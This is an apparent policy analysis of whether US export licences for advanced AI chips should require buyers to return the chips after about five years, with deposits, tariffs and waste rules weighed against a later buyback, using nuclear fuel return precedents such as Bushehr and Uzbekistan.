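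BIS's best leverage over a foreign chip holder is the power to refuse it new chips, much as Russia could withhold fresh fuel from Iran. This works well if the company plans to keep buying American chips, but badly if it is closing down or has switched to a Chinese supplier, and a failing company's chips are the most likely to disappear.

BIS could make the exporter liable when a customer fails to return the chips. Exporters would then choose their customers more carefully and insist on larger deposits or a parent company's guarantee. A signed promise from the buyer would not be enough to protect them. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that, in recent enforcement cases, a buyer's assurances have not protected exporters who had other reasons for doubt. But strict liability for something a foreign company does five years later could drive honest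 sellers out of the riskier markets. It would be fairer to punish an exporter only for careless checks or for failing to report a missing chip.

Two smaller problems concern timing, and careful drafting of the licence condition can solve both. The government generally has five years from a violation to seek a civil penalty, so the condition should make failure to return a chip a violation in itself. The five years would then run from the return deadline rather than from the sale. Exporters normally have to keep records for only five years, so they could lawfully discard the list of serial numbers just as the chips were due back. The condition should require them to keep the list until every chip is accounted for.

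The holder's own government could help most, because its courts and police can reach the chips. In the November rule, BIS says it may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, or lower their status in the export control system. Before approving large sales, BIS could also ask for a written assurance that local courts will enforce the return condition. That would put a promise between governments above the commercial contract, as in a Russian reactor sale.

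BIS has to state the terms of any return duty before the sale. Morrison Foerster describes some of the November rule's claims about the legal status of earlier data centre deployments as contestable. A return duty imposed on chips that a company already owned would face stronger objections, because the company bought them without that condition.

### Bringing old chips across the border

Returned chips may count as electronic waste, which falls under an international treaty, the Basel Convention. Since January 2025, members have needed written consent from the receiving country, and from any country the shipment passes through, before exporting any electronic waste, hazardous or not. The United States never ratified the convention, and members may trade such waste with a non-member only under a separate agreement. Many countries that buy chips have no such agreement with the United States.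 Malaysia has one for sending it hazardous waste, though that agreement may not cover every kind of electronic waste.

The convention treats an object as waste if its holder disposes of it, intends to, or must do so under national law. A working chip shipped for testing and reuse should therefore not count as waste, but the same chip shipped for shredding does. The licence condition should say that chips come back for testing and reuse, and exporters should carry test results to show customs officers. Dead chips should stay in the holder's country and be destroyed there in front of witnesses. Few chips are likely to be dead after five years, so most could travel as ordinary equipment.

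The January tariff could add a large cost when chips return to the United States. If the tariff applied, the importer would owe about $4,600 on a chip worth $18,500, the second-hand price of a two-year-old H100. Morgan Lewis lists exemptions for chips imported for American data centres, research, start-ups and certain other uses. Chips imported for repair or replacement in the United States are also exempt, but apparently on the understanding that the item goes back to its owner, and a chip returned at the end of its term would not go back.

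A returned chip bound for an American data centre would thus escape the tariff, but one that the exporter meant to destroy or resell abroad might not. The Commerce Secretary can approve further exempt uses, so the department that wrote the return condition could also exempt these chips. It should do this before the first sale, because whoever expected to pay the tariff would build it into the price. The exporter could instead collect the chips at a depot in an allied country, which the temporary export exception already allows for items shipped from that country.

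## Requiring return at the sale compared with buying back later

A return condition is worth its trouble only if it works better than waiting and buying the chips back when a government wants them. The case for requiring return at the sale rests on five premises:

1. The supplier has more power over the buyer before delivery than afterwards.
2. Buyers will accept the clause at a tolerable price.
3. The holder will carry out the duty years later.
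4. The supplier will still be able and willing to accept the chip.
5. The chip will still be worth having when it comes back.

The argument holds only if all five are true. If a government kept its leverage after the sale, it would lose little by waiting. If any of the other four were false, it would have a clause that costs money and recovers little.

### Leverage before delivery

Economists call the underlying problem hold-up. One party invests in something that is worth much less outside a particular relationship, and the other party then demands better terms. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, use the example of a printing press. The owner installs it for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run and $4,000 a day to pay off, so the owner just breaks even. The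 next-best customer would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can claim that business is poor and offer little more than $3,500, and the owner does better to accept than to switch customers. The owner can also hold up the publisher by claiming that the press has broken down when no other is available at short notice.

A chip exporter is paid at the sale, so the buyer can't force the price down afterwards. But after delivery, the exporter has lost its chance to ask for anything else. Before delivery, the buyer still needs the chips, which the exporter can withhold, and the licence, which BIS can withhold. Afterwards, a government that wants particular chips out of a particular data centre can buy them only from their owner. Buying similar chips elsewhere wouldn't help, because its aim is to remove the ones in that data centre.

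The economist Raymond Vernon described a similar shift, which scholars call the obsolescing bargain, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains that a multinational company has a strong bargaining position before it invests, because it can go to another country. Once it has built a mine or an oilfield, it can't take the asset home, and local firms gradually learn to do the same work. The host government can then raise taxes or seize the asset. Vernon's model fits the nationalisations of the early 1970s well. For chips, the supplier corresponds to the company, and the chip in the holder's data centre corresponds to the mine.

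The model has worked much less well outside mining and oil. Eden and colleagues report that a 1987 study of manufacturing found little sign that bargains obsolesced, particularly in high technology. Foreign carmakers in Mexico gained power after they arrived, partly because they had become important to local firms and partly because they could promise more technology. AI chips have more in common with car factories than with copper mines, so a supplier may keep a good deal of leverage over a customer who wants its next product, though it keeps very little over one who doesn't.

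The premise therefore holds for a one-off buyer but only partly for a large repeat customer. Bushehr supports the premise, since Iran promised in writing to return its spent fuel while Russia was withholding the first load of fresh fuel.

### What the clause costs the buyer

Suppose a chip costs $30,000, will be worth $6,000 after five years and costs $200 to ship. A holder who returns it then gives up $6,200. If the buyer paid a deposit at the sale, the holder will return the chip only if the refund plus the expected penalty for keeping it is at least $6,200. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

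A government that buys the chip back in year five also spends $6,200, which covers the $6,000 price and $200 for shipping. At 8 per cent interest, that is about $4,220 in today's money.

Now suppose the buyer pays a $6,200 deposit at the sale, which earns 8 per cent, and gets it back with interest when the chip is returned. The deposit costs the buyer nothing in today's money, so the buyer loses only the chip and the shipping, which again comes to $4,220. The two designs therefore cost the same, but the buyer pays under a deposit and the taxpayer pays under a later buyback. Whoever pays also loses more if old chips turn out to be valuable.

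If the deposit earned no interest, the buyer would lose a further $1,980, and whoever held the money would gain. If it earns 8 per cent, a deposit of $4,220 is enough, because it grows to $6,200 by year five. A deposit of $6,200 grows to $9,110, which is $2,910 more than needed.

The clause raises the buyer's effective price for the chip by 14 per cent, from $30,000 to $34,220. Rivals such as China's Huawei sell AI chips without a return clause, and a buyer would have reason to switch if a rival could supply the same computing power for less than $34,220. Nvidia's own chips may be stronger competition, because a Malaysian company could avoid the clause by putting its data centre in Japan, where it would normally need no licence, or by renting computing power from an American cloud company that is exempt from the licence requirement in Malaysia.

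The exporter can meet much of this objection by lowering its price. If it can resell the returned chip for $6,000, it can afford to take about $4,080 off the original price, so the return requirement costs the buyer only the shipping, or about $140 in today's money. The real discount would be smaller, because the exporter would have to test the chips and bear the risk that second-hand prices fall, which could happen if many chips were returned at once. But if a rule made the exporter shred every returned chip, the exporter would have no resale income to share, and buyers would have the most reason to go elsewhere.

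Some buyers may even gain from being able to make a binding commitment to return the chips. *Political Risk as a Hold-Up Problem* (Shotts 2015) models a firm deciding whether to build a factory in a country whose government can't credibly promise not to seize it. If the firm expects to lose the factory before recovering its cost, it doesn't build, and the government collects no tax. The government would be better off if it could make that promise binding. A chip buyer that BIS distrusts is in much the same position, because a licence with a return clause is better than no licence. The clause doesn't help a buyer that would have got the licence anyway.

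The Rooppur case provides little evidence of what buyers would pay to avoid a return clause, because Bangladesh wanted its spent fuel removed and regarded the clause as a benefit.

### Whether the holder will return the chip

Nobody knows at the sale what a chip will be worth in five years. Cao and colleagues tracked second-hand prices for the A100, which was worth roughly 40 per cent of its launch price after five years. At that rate, a $30,000 chip would be worth $12,000, twice the value assumed so far.

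| | Chip worth $6,000 in year five | Chip worth $12,000 in year five |
|---|---|---|
| Refund plus expected penalty needed | $6,200 | $12,200 |
| Cost of a later buyback, in today's money | $4,220 | $8,300 |
| Smallest sufficient deposit, earning 8 per cent | $4,220 | $8,300 |
| Smallest sufficient deposit, earning nothing | $6,200 | $12,200 |
| Effect of a $6,200 deposit earning 8 per cent | Holder gains $2,910 by returning the chip | Holder gains $3,090 by keeping it |

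The $6,200 deposit is too small when old chips are scarce and valuable, which is also when a government is most likely to want them back. An expected penalty could cover the $3,090 shortfall. If BIS could fine the holder twice the original price, or $60,000, a chance of just over 5 per cent that the holder would have to pay would be enough. That chance is plausible for a company with assets in the United States. A shell company will never pay the fine, so the deposit has to provide the whole incentive to return the chips.

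It also helps if others stand to lose when the holder defaults. When Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971, the American company Kennecott had built alliances inside and outside the country and received nearly full compensation, according to Eden and colleagues. Anaconda, also American, had no domestic allies and received nothing. For chips, a guarantee from the holder's parent company or an assurance from its government could have a similar effect.

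Some chips will be missing whatever the terms. Suppose a licence covers 10,000 chips worth $6,000 each in year five, and 500 don't come back. Under the clause, the holder forfeits about $4.6 million in deposits and interest. In a later buyback, the government pays $58.9 million for the other 9,500, and the holder doesn't have to explain the missing 500. If those chips broke, the holder has a good reason to return them under the clause, because a broken chip earns the same refund as a working one. A buyback that pays only for working chips offers no such incentive, so the government can't tell whether the missing chips broke or were smuggled.

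The clause does much less to stop buyers from illegally selling chips while they are new. Epoch AI says smuggled chips can fetch one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a new $30,000 chip could sell for $45,000 to $60,000. The smuggler would forfeit a $6,200 deposit and still make $8,800 to $23,800, before other costs. To wipe out the profit, the deposit would have to be $15,000 to $30,000, or 50% to 100% of the chip's price.

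### A substitute for refuelling

A fuel supplier regains some leverage at each refuelling, although Russia apparently never used it to collect the spent fuel at Bushehr. By contrast, a chip buyer gets everything at delivery. Klein and colleagues say that a contract for a single transaction will not solve hold-up. The parties need a longer relationship, which they can enforce through the courts, with a bond or by withdrawing future business. Withdrawing business works only if the parties would otherwise keep trading.

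Spare parts would be a poor substitute for fuel. Fewer than 1 per cent of recent AI chips seem to need replacing each year, so a buyer could cover five years of failures by ordering about 4 per cent extra at the start. The processors and network cards around the chips fail too, but many other companies sell those.

Software is somewhat better. An exporter could stop supplying updates and security fixes to a holder that kept its chips. Shotts's model helps to show how much this might achieve. The government in the model seizes the factory if

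aP₂ + B − C > tP₂

where P₂ is the factory's long-run profit, a is the share of it that the government thinks it could earn by running the factory itself, t is the tax rate, and B and C are the political benefits and costs of seizure. Seizure is less tempting when a is low, because the factory is worth little without the firm that built it. A chip holder faces a simpler version of this choice. If losing software support halved the value of a $12,000 chip, the holder would be comparing $6,000 of value, plus the $200 saved on shipping, with the refund. The $6,200 deposit that failed before would then work, with the same $2,910 to spare.

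Half is probably too generous, though. The last version of the software would keep running after the updates stopped, and the team that built a cluster from second-hand V100s wrote some of its own software.

Next-generation chips are the nearest equivalent to fresh fuel. Nvidia's chips improve so quickly that a company that wants to keep up has to buy repeatedly. Eden and colleagues similarly argue that a multinational's bargain with a host country need not become obsolete if the multinational can keep offering new investment and technology.

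A holder that keeps 10,000 chips worth $6,000 each gains $62 million, counting the shipping it saves. If BIS then refuses it new chips and it has to buy its next 10,000 on the black market at one and a half times the normal price, it would pay an extra $150 million, so returning the old chips is the better choice. But if Washington blocks new chip sales to the holder's country for an unrelated reason, the holder no longer gains anything by returning the old ones.

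BIS would find it easier than Rosatom to carry out a threat to withhold supply, because BIS earns nothing from chip sales, whereas Rosatom would have lost revenue by withholding fuel from Iran. Complaints from chip exporters could reduce this advantage.

### Whether the supplier will accept the chip

Russia at first had a duty to take back spent fuel, but once the fuel became a burden, it only offered to do so, on terms that changed. A returned chip should be less of a burden, because it needs no repository and the exporter can usually resell it.

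The exporter's incentives change if old chips become nearly worthless. A batch of V100s sold for $60 a chip in 2026. An exporter that held the deposit itself and owed a $9,110 refund on such a chip would be tempted to refuse the return over faults in the paperwork. If a bank holds the deposit, the exporter loses only the cost of handling the chip, which is too little to make refusal attractive. The greater risk is that a future government changes the rules on importing or reselling chips, which the exporter can't control.

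### Whether the chip is still worth having

Measured by relative speed, a chip loses about nine-tenths of its strategic importance in five years, but requiring its return sooner would make the clause far more expensive. A buyer who paid $32,000 for an H100 in 2024 and had to return it two years later would have given up a chip worth $18,500. Including shipping, that cost is about $16,000 when discounted to the date of sale, or half the purchase price.

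This trade-off is the main difficulty in the case for requiring return, and a resale discount only partly eases it. A five-year clause has to be justified by the number of chips it recovers, since 10,000 returned A100s can still do the work of about 2,000 recent chips. Suppliers of reactor fuel don't face this trade-off, because the plutonium in spent fuel lasts for thousands of years.

### The case for waiting

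A later buyback can cover the millions of chips already abroad, which a new licence condition can't easily do. It also adds no cost to new sales, so it doesn't push foreign buyers towards Huawei.

Buying back later can also be selective. Suppose that after five years the government wants back only one in ten of the 10,000 chips it licensed. At $6,200 each, it spends $6.2 million. A clause would have made the holders give up all 10,000 chips, worth $60 million, and pay another $2 million to ship them. By waiting, the government will also know which buyers have become a worry and whether old chips still matter, and it may never need to spend anything. If the returned chips can't be resold, the buyback price could rise tenfold before buying a tenth of the chips cost as much as recovering all of them under a clause.

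Buying back later lets the holder set the price. A holder who learns that the US government urgently wants a particular cluster out of the country has no reason to accept the market price, and can refuse to sell at all. The holders most likely to refuse are often the ones the government is most worried about.

The United States has had this problem with its own nuclear exports. Research reactors, which serve science and medicine rather than produce electricity, have often used highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 per cent uranium-235. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a study by Congress's auditors, examines a programme that the Energy Department set up in 1996 to take American fuel back from such reactors. By late 2004 it had recovered 914 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 20 weapons. But participation was voluntary, and 11 of the 23 countries that still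 held American material had no plans to return all of it. The department's inspector general expected the programme to recover only about half of the eligible uranium.

Operators in rich countries paid the United States up to $4,500 a kilogram to take the fuel, so this wasn't a buyback. But the reasons for staying out are relevant to chips. Reactors in Jamaica and Mexico had enough fuel for many years and might go on using it. Some operators didn't want to pay to convert their reactors to low-enriched fuel. Informal approaches to Iran and Pakistan failed. A government trying to buy back chips should expect similar refusals from owners whose chips still work and from governments with which it is on bad terms.

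### Uzbekistan, where both were tried

A research reactor near Tashkent allows a direct comparison, because its fuel went back to Russia under both kinds of arrangement. The reactor started up in 1959 and later ran on uranium enriched to as much as 90 per cent. Lebedev, in *Return to the Russian Federation of Irradiated Fuel Assemblies*, reports that 449 spent assemblies went back between 1974 and 1991. (The counts by fuel type in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia to take spent fuel of Uzbekistan's research reactors* (2012) add up to only 384.)

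The returns stopped when the Soviet Union broke up. Reactor operators had no money for them, and Russia's 1995 rules on importing spent fuel didn't apply to fuel from research reactors. Only the laws of 2001 made returns possible again. By then the reactor's store, 137 kilometres from the Afghan border, held 259 assemblies.

The United States offered to pay for removing spent fuel from a reactor in Uzbekistan if the reactor changed to low-enriched fuel. The Energy Department signed an agreement with Uzbekistan in March 2002, but by July 2004 the Russian government had not finished its environmental assessment. The first spent fuel left in January 2006 and the last of that batch in April, according to *Ten Years of IAEA Cooperation with the Russian Research Reactor Fuel Return* (Tozser, Adelfang and Bradley, 2011). Later shipments removed the rest of the country's highly enriched uranium.

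| Date | What left Uzbekistan for Russia | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1991 | Spent fuel | 449 assemblies |
| 1992–2005 | No spent fuel | None |
| September 2004 | Unused highly enriched fuel | 3 kilograms |
| January–April 2006 | Spent fuel, in four shipments | 252 assemblies with 63 kilograms of highly enriched uranium |
| 2012 | Spent fuel | 72.8 kilograms |
| September 2015 | Liquid fuel from a second research reactor | 5 kilograms |

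The 2012 figure comes from *Cooperative Program Removes Highly Enriched Uranium from Uzbekistan*, a release by NNSA, the branch of the Energy Department that ran the programme. The 2015 figure comes from Reif's *HEU Removed From Three Countries* (2015). Tozser and colleagues put the unused fuel at 3 kilograms, as does GAO, while the IAEA's *Bombs Grade "Spent" Nuclear Material Removed From Uzbekistan* puts it at nearly 11.

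GAO reports that Russia estimated in advance that the 2006 removal would cost $5.7 million. The estimate covered transport, security, storage and a fee for managing the fuel. It works out at about $23,000 an assembly, or $90,000 for each kilogram of highly enriched uranium. Russia wouldn't agree to a fixed fee for later shipments, because its costs might rise. Russia was the only country likely to take the fuel, so the United States had little choice about the price.

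The comparison has limits. Before 1991 Uzbekistan was a Soviet republic, so the fuel was moving within one state and no export clause was involved. The later removal was also a paid service rather than a purchase of the fuel, and the holder wanted the material gone. Still, the later deal eventually removed all the fuel after the routine arrangement had collapsed, which is a point in favour of acting later.

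Nearly fifteen years passed between the end of the Soviet returns and the first shipment in 2006. By then, the IAEA says, the fuel had lost the intense radioactivity that would have deterred a thief, so it had become more dangerous to leave where it was. The same delay would have mattered far more for chips, because a chip left for fifteen years would hardly be worth collecting.

A duty to accept returns can also fail through oversight, as in Uzbekistan's case, where Russia's 1995 rules left out research reactors. The US tariff exemptions may similarly leave out chips returned at the end of a licence term.

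### Combining the two

The Uzbek reactor kept running after it gave up its highly enriched fuel because Russia agreed to replace it with low-enriched fuel. A chip exporter could offer a similar trade-in, with the deposit counting towards the price of new chips. This would suit repeat customers and lead to further sales, but it wouldn't help recover chips from a holder that BIS no longer wants exporters to supply.

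Alternatively, the buyer could give the exporter, or the US government in its place, an option at the sale to buy the chip in year five for $7,000 plus shipping. If the chip is then worth $6,000, the option has no value and the government can buy at the market price. If the chip is worth $12,000, the option saves $5,000. If the two values are equally likely, the average saving is $2,500 in year five, or about $1,700 in today's money. The buyer should ask for a discount of about that much, which is less than 6 per cent of the chip's original price.

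On average, the discount costs as much as the option saves. The option is still useful because it caps the buyback price, so the holder can't demand more after learning how badly the government wants the chip. The government can also leave the chip where it is if it no longer matters. An option therefore keeps most of the flexibility of a later buyback and addresses its main weakness, but it works only for chips sold after the rule takes effect.

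The holder could still keep the chip and claim to have lost it. If the chip is worth $12,000 and the preset price is $7,000, the holder would gain $5,000 by doing this. Losing a deposit of about $3,400, which would grow to $5,000 at 8 per cent, would cancel that gain. That deposit is less than half the $8,300 needed when the holder gets nothing for the chip itself. If the government didn't use its option, the holder would get the deposit back by showing that it still had the chip.

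Contract theory gives some support to simple designs like these. *Option Contracts and Renegotiation* (Nöldeke and Schmidt, 1995) shows that an option contract can solve a standard version of the hold-up problem if courts can verify whether the seller delivered the goods. In that contract, the seller decides whether to deliver, and the payment depends on whether it does. When a chip is returned, the holder delivers it, so a refundable deposit is closer to that contract than the government's option to buy is. Delivery is easy enough to prove because a laboratory can check a chip's identity. It is harder to find a court in the holder's country that will enforce the contract.

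These measures would deter a smuggler in the first months only if the deposit started much higher. The buyer could pay $15,000 at the sale and get $2,500 back after each of the first four years in which location checks found the chip in the right place. The remaining $5,000 would then back the preset price in year five. If the account paid 4 per cent interest and the buyer borrowed at 8 per cent, the deposit would cost the buyer about $1,660 in today's money. Losing the full $15,000 would wipe out a smuggler's profit on a new chip that sold for $45,000 on the black market, but a smuggler who could get $60,000 would still make $15,000.
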